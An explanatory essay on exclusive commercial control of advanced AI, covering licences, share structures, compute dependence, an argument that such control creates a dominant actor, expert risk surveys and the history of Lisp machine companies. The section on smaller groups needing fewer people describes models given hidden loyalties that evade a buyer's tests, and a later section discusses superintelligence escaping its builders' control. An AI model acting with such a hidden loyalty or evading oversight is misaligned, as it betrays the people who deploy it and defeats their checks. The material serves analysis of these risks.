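# Exclusive Commercial Control of Advanced AI: Whether It Concentrates Power and How Researchers Have Responded

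## What it means to control an AI design

Exclusive commercial control of advanced AI means that one company or investor holds the sole right to decide who may build, use or sell a given AI system. It usually starts when researchers seek funding to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The researchers cannot pay for it themselves, and funders tend to want ownership, a say in decisions or sole rights to the technology in return. Some researchers have refused such terms or tried to rewrite them because they feared that whoever owned the first AGI would gain an advantage nobody else could undo.

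### What a funder can control

Strictly speaking, an AI design is the methods and the code: how the parts of a model fit together, how to train it, and the software that does the training. A design costs almost nothing to copy. Its owner can keep it exclusive only through secrecy or legal rights, and secrets leak because engineers carry much of the design in their heads. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. In their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), one company described employees working inside the partner firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

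A model's weights are separate from its design. They are the billions or trillions of numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. A developer can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access, or let anyone download them, as the makers of open-weight models do. A funder with only the weights can use today's model, but it also needs the design to build the next one.

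It also needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. This takes specialised chips, fast networks between them, buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Unlike code, which any number of people can use at once, a chip running one company's job is unavailable to everyone else. Its owner can also stop renting it out.

Distribution, the route to customers, is easier to overlook. Cloud companies sell other firms' models to businesses that already have accounts with them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made 48% of its revenue this way in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Besides a fee, a cloud company in that position can ask for limits on how the developer sells its own models. In at least one of the partnerships that the FTC staff examined, the developer could not release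 a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or draw customers away by offering a better version directly.

The last form of control is over the organisation itself. Control rights are the powers to decide what a developer does: votes, board seats, vetoes, and the right to appoint or dismiss its head. A person with enough of these rights decides what happens to the developer's current and future designs, weights and compute contracts.

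### What money bought in 2005 and what it buys now

*What would it take to move rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) sets out a budget for building AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of AGI's most persistent advocates, had been refining a single design since about 1996 and wanted 33 people to build it. At an average of $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Hardware and a decent office brought the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, by which time Goertzel expected to have an "AGI toddler" that could learn from teaching. Goertzel added that the estimate had hardly changed in the previous five years, so the budget also applies to 2005.

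About 86% of that money is salaries. Goertzel thought the computers of the day were powerful enough. So in 2005 a funder could buy mostly skilled people's time, plus a claim on the design they produced and shares in whatever company employed them. The project had no finished system whose weights anyone could hold, and anyone could buy the machines.

Goertzel's price was almost certainly far too low. By early 2017 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, had concluded that it would need billions of dollars for the compute to build AGI. In 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer (an organisation that builds models at or near the best capability of the day), spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of its operating expenses, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That is roughly ten thousand times what Goertzel had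 allowed each year for hardware and office together.

Some of that compute serves paying customers, so the comparison slightly overstates the change. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, and customers still wanted more than the company had the machines to supply.

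Compute is therefore what a developer is now most likely to trade control for. The design is still valuable, and the cloud companies in the FTC study negotiated for access to it, but compute is harder to get. A company that has compute can pay to learn how to design models. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build frontier models until its own could compete. Researchers who have the knowledge but no compute have to find someone who can supply it.

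### The legal forms

Funders take control through a handful of standard arrangements. The examples below all concern one imaginary lab.

| Form | What the funder gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | The whole organisation and everything it owns | A search company buys the lab, and the lab's head now answers to the search company's |
| Exclusive licence | The sole right to use or sell the technology, wholly or for stated uses | The lab still owns its code, but only one software company may sell products that run on it |
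| Licence limited by field | The sole right within one line of business | Only one drug maker may use the system to design medicines; the lab sells it freely for everything else |
| Licence limited by term | The sole right for a set number of years | The software company's sole right lapses after seven years |
| Equity | A share of the company's value, usually with votes | An investor pays $10 million for a tenth of the shares |
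| Board seats | A part in setting strategy, approving budgets and choosing the head | The investor names two of the five directors |
| Veto | The power to block certain decisions | The lab cannot sell itself or publish its weights unless the investor agrees |
| Sole-supplier cloud contract | All the lab's spending on compute, and the power to refuse it more | The lab may train its models only on one cloud company's machines |

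A sale gives the most control, because the buyer acquires the design, the weights and the organisation together. Google bought the AI lab DeepMind this way in 2014 for $500 million (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*). A licence leaves the founders in charge of the organisation, but how much independence that gives them depends on the licence's scope. If they grant one company sole rights to everything they will ever make, they still run the lab but can have only one customer.

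Limits on a licence work well for ordinary inventions but less obviously for AGI. Limiting a licence by field requires being able to tell the fields apart, and a system able to do most intellectual work would belong to nearly all of them. A time limit is useful only if the technology is still worth having when the licence ends. If the holder can use its seven years to get permanently ahead, the lab gains very little from the expiry date.

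Some contracts tie the limit to an event instead. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were at one time due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, as the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An AGI clause like this one changes or ends a partner's rights once somebody declares AGI, so much depends on who makes that declaration.

A board can hold a veto just as an investor can. According to correspondence that OpenAI later published, its founders planned bylaws before its launch in December 2015 that would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. What such a veto protects depends on who holds it, since an investor could use the same legal device to block a sale.

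Real deals mix several forms. The partnerships in the FTC study combined equity and a share of revenue with, in varying degrees, rights to be consulted, exclusive or preferential terms, and access to the developer's technology. They also required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The FTC staff called this "circular spending", as the invested money comes back to the investor as sales. It helps explain why cloud companies can take risks that a bank would not. One cloud company reasoned in its internal papers that if the developer failed to pay, the company could rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

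### How ownership and control come apart

Company law does not require control to go to whoever puts in most of the money, though people often assume that is who ends up in charge.

Suppose a lab worth $20 million raises $80 million from investors, making it worth $100 million. If it has 100 shares, the founders hold 20 and the investors 80. With one vote per share, the investors outvote the founders four to one and can replace them. If each of the founders' shares carries ten votes instead, the founders have 200 of the 280 votes, about 71%, but are still entitled to only a fifth of the profits.

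More generally, founders who own a fraction *f* of the shares, with *k* votes on each, hold *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. They keep a majority as long as *f* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, they need to own more than one share in eleven. The lab in the example could therefore raise any amount under $200 million at the same valuation without its founders losing their majority. This protection is large, but each new issue of one-vote shares reduces it, which is a difficulty for a business that keeps needing money.

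Companies that give insiders extra votes often give them ten per share. When SpaceX prepared to go public, it gave ten votes to each share held by Elon Musk and a few other insiders and one vote to each share the public could buy, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk to retain control via supervoting shares* (2026). In 2025, 41% of all companies going public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

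Those figures come from Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which also describes a way to keep control from wearing away. For its stock-market listing, Anthropic created a single share, held jointly by its seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The share pays nothing, and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders fail to agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Each founder also owns about 3.2% of the ordinary voting stock after the listing, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together have less than a quarter of that stock but well over half the votes.

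Even so, they do not choose most of the board. That power belongs to a trust, which holds another single share with no claim on profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees should have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. Three different groups can therefore hold the rights to profits, the shareholder votes and the power to choose directors.

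In the 80,000 Hours interview, Chan Loui said that a share in a leading AI developer can be worth fighting over even if it pays nothing, because control lets its holder guide the work from the inside. Money could hardly compensate for losing that control, which Chan Loui described as "a position that is rare."

Votes, however, don't account for all the influence over a company. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, so they have no formal control. But they also supply its compute, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, the Hindustan Times reported. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors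 that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. This dependence gives Amazon and Google leverage, though it is less definite than a legal right to decide. Having several suppliers weakens the leverage of any one of them, and the cloud companies would lose a very large customer if they pressed too hard.

### Market power and political power

People object to exclusive control for different reasons. Some worry about market power, the ability to set prices with little concern for competitors or to shut rivals out. The FTC staff, for example, raised concerns that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might give others less access to chips, and that contracts might make it too costly for a developer to change suppliers. The staff listed these as possibilities to watch and made no finding that they had happened.

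Others fear political power, meaning the ability to escape government or direct it. A company with this power could ignore a court order because nobody could enforce it, or could dictate the law itself. A dominant actor is a company, state or person whose advantage is so large that others can no longer check it. Merchant describes Musk's attempt to talk DeepMind's founder out of selling to Google. This looks like a worry about political power, since Musk's complaint was about who would control AI and had little to do with its price. Merchant suspects that Musk also had business reasons to want Google held back. The two motives are hard to separate because Musk is both a critic and a competitor.

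Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules, for example by settling what research a model's users may do or whose account to suspend. Marciniak sees the greatest danger to people's rights when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. Marciniak does not treat size as wrong in itself. Companies can also put pressure on governments. A few very large buyers of electricity for data centres may be able to shape a region's plans for its grid while remaining free to build elsewhere. None of this amounts to directing a state, but it suggests how commercial power could gradually become political power.

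The distinction between market power and political power matters most for remedies. A government can counter market power by blocking a merger, striking out an exclusive term or ordering a company to supply its rivals. These measures require a government stronger than the company, and people who fear political power doubt that the government would still be stronger. If a lab grants one firm a seven-year exclusive licence, a competition lawyer will want to know whether customers have a decent substitute and whether the price is fair. Someone worried about a dominant actor will ask what the firm could do in seven years and whether anyone could take the licence back.

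## The argument that exclusive control creates a dominant actor

An exclusive licence on an ordinary invention can make its holder rich, but the holder still has to obey the courts. People who fear exclusive control of AGI think it could go further, because AGI could do the work for which companies and governments now depend on people. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can replace skilled labour in most fields, including research.
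2. Whoever holds the sole rights to it can keep it from everyone else.
3. The advantage feeds on itself, because the AI earns money for more compute and does the research that improves it.
4. The powerful no longer need the people whose cooperation used to limit them, such as employees, officials and soldiers.
5. A company in this position can turn its commercial lead into political power and then keep it.

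Each premise builds on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance, which is still high for an irreversible outcome.

### Replacing skilled labour

An AI that makes engineers faster is not enough for this argument. Its owner has to be able to do without the engineers.

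*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total thinking work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster. Once the two totals are comparable, research would speed up sharply, and they think a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than ten years. A company with sole rights to the AI behind this would control something like most of the world's research capacity.

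Developers have not yet automated their own research, although they are moving quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, succeed at its research work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs finished models.

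AI models do worst where success is hard to define. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked several to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for the argument because a company still depends on people if it needs them to decide what is worth doing, and those people can refuse or leave. But OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so the gap may not last.

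### Keeping it from everyone else

A licence only keeps the technology from people who would have got it from that lab. It doesn't bind a rival that builds an equally good system independently, and the closest rivals have lately been months behind rather than years. So the second premise holds only if rivals can't close the gap or there is some way to stop them.

The holder also needs money, usually from customers. A company that sells full access to its best model gives its customers much of its advantage. The obvious way to avoid this is to sell one model and keep a better one in-house.

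Anthropic has recently used unreleased models in its research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own development and learned of three such models, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. The figure deserves little weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But the arrangement shows that a developer can work for months with tools nobody else has.

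Outsiders would also struggle to tell how large such an advantage was. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. Evaluators get access to such evidence only if company policy allows it. Governments and rivals might find out late if a company were getting far ahead.

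### How the advantage feeds on itself

An AI company can use its revenue to buy more compute, train a better model, and earn more revenue. Many large companies have grown through a similar loop, and investors can interrupt it by giving a rival the money to catch up.

AI-run research is a more unusual advantage. If a model helps design its successor, a lead in capability becomes a lead in research, and rivals cannot get the missing model from an investor. METR found signs of this at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and attributed most of it to AI, although people still directed the work. Because parts of the report are redacted, readers have to take much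 of this on trust, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much."

Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and the runner-up follows the leader's path *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the runner-up.

METR's best-known measure gives two values for *d*. This measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

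| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 100 |

So a six-month lead is worth far more in a fast-moving field. But the ratio of the leader's capabilities to the runner-up's stays the same as long as both improve at the same rate. It grows only if the leader improves faster, perhaps because only the leader has the AI that does the research.

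If the leader doubles every 3.6 months and the runner-up every seven, and the runner-up starts six months behind, the ratio of leader to runner-up after *t* months is 1.8 × 2^(*t*/3.6 − *t*/7). That ratio is 5.6 after one year and 17 after two. After two years, the runner-up would need about 29 more months to reach the level the leader has already reached.

METR's findings don't show which of these cases is real, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. OpenAI is also using agents to speed up its research, so the leading developers may be accelerating together. A central disagreement in the 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was whether one project could pull away from all the others.

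### Why task length is not power

The ratios in the table compare task lengths. A developer whose models can handle tasks 3.2 times as long does not have 3.2 times the power, or even 3.2 times the useful output.

In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors lists its limits. Time horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve viewing and using a computer screen than on software tasks. Some jobs aren't worth automating unless a model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a model that succeeds half the time is no use for them. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that a company can automate, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

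The time horizon of any single model is also very uncertain. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. A threefold lead could easily fall within that uncertainty, though comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. The trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

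Others doubt that the trend describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. On the companies' own research tasks, the models can complete only much shorter tasks than the extrapolations imply, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to calculate a developer's real advantage by putting 3.6 months into the formula, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, since OpenAI's success rates rose substantially over the same year.

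Power depends on what a capability can do to other people, so even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor measure of power. A model that writes software three times as well as its rivals may only give its owner a better product. But if a slightly better model can break into networks that no rival model can defend, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

### When the powerful need fewer people

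Rulers and company heads have always needed other people to carry out their orders. This limits them even when the law does not, since employees can strike, officials can leak and soldiers can refuse to fire. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites an analysis that applies this reasoning to AI. On that view, power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. As AI substitutes for these, strikes, consumer choice and even voting may become less effective.

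*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a small group seize control of a state.

If the head of a company replaces its engineers, lawyers and security staff with AI systems loyal only to the head, nobody is left who might object to an illegal order or tell a journalist about it. The same could happen in a government or an army.

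A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve the developer's interests secretly while appearing to work normally for everyone else. If a defence ministry bought the model and built it into its weapons and communications, the developer would have a secret route into the armed forces. The loyalty would have to go undetected in the ministry's tests and persist through every later update to the model.

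The third is exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities, such as planning strategy, designing weapons and attacking computer systems. A small group with the only AI that is very good at these things might defeat much larger organisations.

Exclusive access is the danger most closely tied to exclusive commercial control. A sole licence might not create it, since the holder may sell the technology widely, but it gives one party the right to decide who gets access. Hidden loyalties are also possible in a competitive market, but they would be more dangerous with a single supplier, because a government that buys from several developers can use one developer's models to inspect another's. Loyal workforces depend least on who holds the licence, since any leader with enough AI and no internal checks could build one.

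The fourth premise also depends on AI replacing people in enough physical jobs. Armies, police forces and power stations still need people for physical work. METR's list of limits puts the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Until robots improve a great deal, a group with very capable software would still have to persuade, pay or deceive many people, any of whom could refuse.

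### From a commercial lead to a political one

A rich company with no army is still subject to the state it operates in. Police can enter its offices, and the government can cut off the electricity to its data centres. Anyone defending the last premise therefore has to explain why the state would fail to act.

Institutions might be too slow to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of the past century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still need the same amount of time to think and argue, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables. A competition case can take years, and a company using AI to speed up its research might be very different by the time the case ended.

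The state might also depend too heavily on the company to confront it. If government tax offices, hospitals and armed forces all ran on one company's AI, cutting off that AI would shut down much of the government. The company's head could then win large concessions without making threats. A head of government might even prefer to ally with the company and use its AI against political opponents.

People disagree about how soon any of this could happen. According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, said in late 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. The magazine describes the view that a coup could happen that soon as an outlier, and reports that most people in the same circle expect such extreme risks in a few years.

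An actor that seized power would also have to keep it. Past dictators have lost power by growing old, falling out with their generals or losing wars. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the outcomes from which humanity would never recover. AI could make a regime that stable only if it kept obeying the ruler or a chosen successor for decades and no foreign power was strong enough to intervene. Whether these conditions would hold seems the least certain part of the argument and the hardest to test in advance.

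### Why a long licence is more dangerous than a short one

An early investor has to agree on a price before anyone knows what the technology will be worth. Suppose an investor pays a lab $25 million for permanent sole rights to everything it develops. Both sides think there is one chance in 40,000 that the work leads to an AGI worth $1 trillion, and that otherwise it will be worth nothing. On those odds, $25 million is a fair price, and neither side has cheated the other. But if the work does lead to AGI, the investor will own a trillion-dollar technology and the lab will have nothing left to bargain with.

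With a seven-year licence, the rights would return to the lab when the term ended. The lab could then sell them again, now that everybody knew their value, divide them among several buyers, or decide that no single company should have them.

The difference between a temporary and a permanent licence is greatest when most of the value comes late. A licence that earned $1 million in its first year, with earnings doubling every year after, would earn $127 million over seven years and about $1.05 trillion over twenty. Someone who held it for only the first seven years would receive about one part in 8,000 of the twenty-year total. Few technologies double in value every year for two decades, and money later is worth less than money now. But the example shows why permanent rights, bought cheaply while a technology is primitive, can end up covering nearly all of what it is ever worth.

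An expiry date also helps check power, because it ends the holder's rights without anyone having to prove abuse. If the licence is permanent, critics have to rely on a court or a legislature, and the holder will probably be strongest when they most need to challenge it.

Whether a licence term is short depends on the pace of progress. Seven years allows 12 doublings at seven months each, but 23 at 3.6 months each. A short licence therefore protects against a slow accumulation of power much better than against a sudden jump.

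### Whether a company would control what it builds

Most of this argument assumes that the AI does what its owner wants. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre disputes this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Aguirre argues that even the company that won the race to build such a system couldn't control it, and that the system would absorb power instead of giving it to its builders. It would think much faster than the people supervising it, and in ways they couldn't follow. Competition would also push the company to hand over more and more decisions, because stopping to check everything would make it fall behind.

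If Aguirre is right, the fifth premise fails for superintelligence, because no company ends up in charge. But a company may not need superintelligence to become dominant. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's routes to power could work with AI that is as good as skilled people, available in huge numbers and still obedient. A company could have such AI before superintelligence, and might use it to remove the outside checks that would have stopped it from going further.

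The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. If the danger is one company having too much control, dividing the rights among several makes sense. But that does little good if none of them can control what they build, and more competitors could make the race more reckless.

### Whether ownership would still count

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge raises a different doubt, about the assumption people often make that whoever owns the AI will live off the proceeds and stay in charge of an economy that AI runs. Millidge thinks legal ownership is a weak source of power for people who no longer do or understand the work. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the property at the start of the industrial age, but lost much of their influence to the people who ran the new industries.

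An exclusive licence protects its holder only as far as courts and officials enforce it. If AI systems manage the companies, write the contracts and advise the judges, a licence signed years earlier may have little effect.

However, a licence holder that also has the weights and the data centres has practical control that doesn't depend on a court, at least while the systems obey it. Ownership matters most in the early years, when courts still work normally and the holder can use its rights to exclude rivals and collect the revenue. Millidge's point applies equally to the legal limits on a holder, because an expiry date or a board's veto may also stop working if contracts lose their force.

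### How likely experts think it is

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI, including what they call power centralisation. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

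For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

| | Power centralisation |
|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.47 (the highest of any risk was 3.49) |
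| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) |
| The same, if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 23.5% (only weapons and cyberattacks had more, at 26.8%) |

Power centralisation was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions in place. One participant called it perhaps the most persistent, because the organisations developing AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. The experts agreed that people who use AI are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. They rated the companies that supply compute and data among the least vulnerable to AI risks in general.

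These figures are probably too high. The participants specialise in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The participants also disagreed widely about this risk, which has no historical rate on which to base an estimate.

The category is also much broader than a dominant actor. Its full name includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", so a large rise in inequality would count, as would a government that used AI to entrench itself. The financial threshold is low for the industry, since Anthropic alone has promised to spend more than that with Google. The experts' estimates therefore imply that the chance of a single company gaining lasting dominance by 2030 is below 18%, perhaps far below. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the years after 2030,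 when a company that had bought permanent rights early would still hold them.

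## Why early researchers resisted giving investors control

Fear of a dominant actor is a fairly recent reason for turning investors away. The programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who fell out over venture capital around 1980 were arguing about who should run a small computer company and whether they could keep sharing their code. The founders of small AGI projects about twenty years later mostly wanted investors and couldn't find enough. By 2004, some objected to investors because of what AGI might do to the world, but they worried more about investors distracting researchers from safety than about an investor ending up in charge.

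### A company without venture capital

In the 1970s the MIT AI Lab let any competent programmer change almost anything on its computers. Its programmers, who called themselves hackers, left file protection out of their operating system so anyone could fix faults in anyone else's work. They also designed the Lisp machine, a personal computer built to run Lisp, the programming language the lab used for nearly everything. By about 1980 the lab had made around 30 of these machines, and researchers elsewhere wanted to buy them.

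Richard Greenblatt, the machine's main inventor, wanted to avoid depending on professional investors and thought customers could finance a company. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), he recalls that quite a few were willing to pay $80,000 each in advance, and that the lab already had a working system for producing the machines. Greenblatt put $10,000 into the company, Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI), mostly for brochures. It also had a little outside money from the start, about $100,000 from a partner's father.

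Richard Stallman, another of the lab's programmers, wrote soon afterwards in *The Road to GNU* (1983) that Greenblatt wanted a company that would grow slowly and give hackers a living, and that he expected investors to insist on conventional methods. In his own account more than twenty years later, Greenblatt said little about ideals and gave a more practical reason. He saw no need for venture capital because he had buyers and a product.

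Greenblatt had brought in Russell Noftsker, a former administrator at the lab, for his business experience, but Noftsker and most of the team decided to raise venture capital and founded a rival company, Symbolics. One of its founders, Dan Weinreb, later defended the decision in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, calling it totally unrealistic to manufacture computers without outside capital. He adds that Greenblatt meant to be chief executive and that the others very much doubted he could run a company. Without investors, Greenblatt would have run the company, so his colleagues were choosing between his control and that of investors.

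Greenblatt's method worked at first. For a while LMI took in more money than it spent, and it made about 35 of the original machines. If each sold for $80,000, they would have brought in $2.8 million, enough to keep a small workshop going but not much for designing a new computer.

### What Stallman refused

Stallman joined neither company. Greenblatt was willing to share the operating system but thought application programs could stay proprietary, while Stallman wanted to share both. His objection was therefore broader than Greenblatt's, since he opposed anyone having the right to withhold a program, whether or not they had investors.

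MIT had licensed the Lisp machine software to both Symbolics and LMI, so neither had sole rights to it. For about a year, the two companies and the lab shared their improvements. According to Stallman, Symbolics told the lab in March 1982 that it could use the company's improvements only if it didn't pass them on to LMI. Weinreb says this restriction was part of the MIT licence, which LMI had also signed, and that LMI kept its own changes to itself.

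Whichever account is right, a non-exclusive licence on the original software did not keep the work shared for long. Each company had exclusive rights to whatever it added, and the shared version would soon be out of date unless someone kept improving it.

For about a year and a half, Stallman read the documentation for each new Symbolics feature, wrote a mostly compatible version, and gave it to the lab and LMI. He thought his system was as good as the Symbolics one and sometimes better. Weinreb says that Stallman copied only small improvements, a very small fraction of what Symbolics was developing, and that the company caught him looking at its code several times. Both agree that he was following designs Symbolics had already worked out, which takes much less effort than inventing them.

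The contest ended when Symbolics had its next, faster machine ready before LMI did, and the lab's users began moving to it. Stallman was a very good programmer who could more or less keep up with a company's software alone, but he couldn't build a computer, and the new machine was too different from the old one for his version of the software to be practical.

### Losing the lab

Stallman says much more about losing colleagues than about losing rights. The lab's main computer broke in February 1982 and nobody repaired it. People stopped training new hackers because they expected Symbolics to hire them away, and the group that used to go out for dinner every night broke up.

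Stallman and Weinreb disagree about how far Symbolics caused this. Stallman says every hacker but him ended up at one company or the other. Weinreb says Symbolics hired only four full-time people and one part-time person from the AI Lab, and argues that they would have left even if there had been only one company. The small number contradicts Stallman less than it seems to, because a few people can be most of those who know how to maintain a system. Whether they would have left anyway is harder to judge, because Greenblatt had planned for people to divide their time between LMI and the lab. If, as Stallman says, Symbolics ended this arrangement by accusing them of a conflict of interest, a single company under Greenblatt might have done the lab less harm.

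Stallman suspected Symbolics of wanting a monopoly and thought it had destroyed the lab on purpose. Weinreb calls it pure fantasy that Symbolics set out to destroy LMI, and says the two companies rarely competed for the same sale. Even in Stallman's version, he feared market power in a small industry, and nobody in the dispute suggested that the owner of the Lisp machine could defy a government.

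Stallman used political language about computers themselves. The hackers called security features "fascism" because they let a few people decide what everyone else could do. He thought that whoever controls a system other people need has power over them, though he wasn't predicting that a software company would take over the state. He concluded that he had to leave MIT, which tried to license anything useful made there, and write GNU, a free replacement for the Unix operating system.

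### How Greenblatt lost control anyway

LMI eventually needed more capital to develop its next machines. In the Computer History Museum interview, Greenblatt describes a three-way deal in which Texas Instruments supplied most of the money. LMI licensed some of its software to Texas Instruments, and Greenblatt travelled there several times to explain how everything worked. Texas Instruments then released a competing Lisp machine.

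LMI later raised much more money and moved its manufacturing into a large new building. Greenblatt wanted the company to stop making hardware and concentrate on software, but control had passed to venture capitalists and the presidents they appointed, who wanted to make computers. The interviewer puts the venture money at $40 million. Greenblatt remembers long rows of expensive furniture and a circuit-testing machine that cost at least $750,000.

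LMI was in trouble by the time Greenblatt tried to leave. He had an employment contract, and the president didn't want him advising one of LMI's large customers, so the company paid him to do nothing for at least six months. It then went bankrupt. Greenblatt also blames employees who left with a valuable program for controlling industrial processes and started their own firm. Venture capitalists controlled LMI, but that didn't stop these employees from leaving with what they knew. LMI sued them and received only a nominal payment.

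By starting without venture capital, Greenblatt kept control for a few years, but he lost it once the company had to grow. The same could happen to any lab that starts with its own money and then needs ten times as much for the next stage.

Accepting venture capital early didn't save Symbolics either. The company went public, and its revenue rose until 1986, but it lost money from 1987 to 1989. Weinreb blames cheaper general-purpose computers, a collapse of interest in AI, and long leases on offices the company didn't need. He also says the board replaced much of the senior management with chief executives who did a poor job. Founders at both companies thus had reason to complain about managers they hadn't chosen, although Symbolics had sold a lot of computers by then.

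### Webmind wanted investors

Ben Goertzel, who drew up the 2010 budget for AGI, was more willing to take investors' money than Greenblatt, who held out against them to protect a design. In 1998 Goertzel and five co-founders started Webmind, a company that aimed to build a thinking machine and pay for it by selling software that predicted financial markets. The first money came from one founder's family. An article in The Wall Street Journal then attracted wealthy individuals, and a small Chicago venture capital firm followed.

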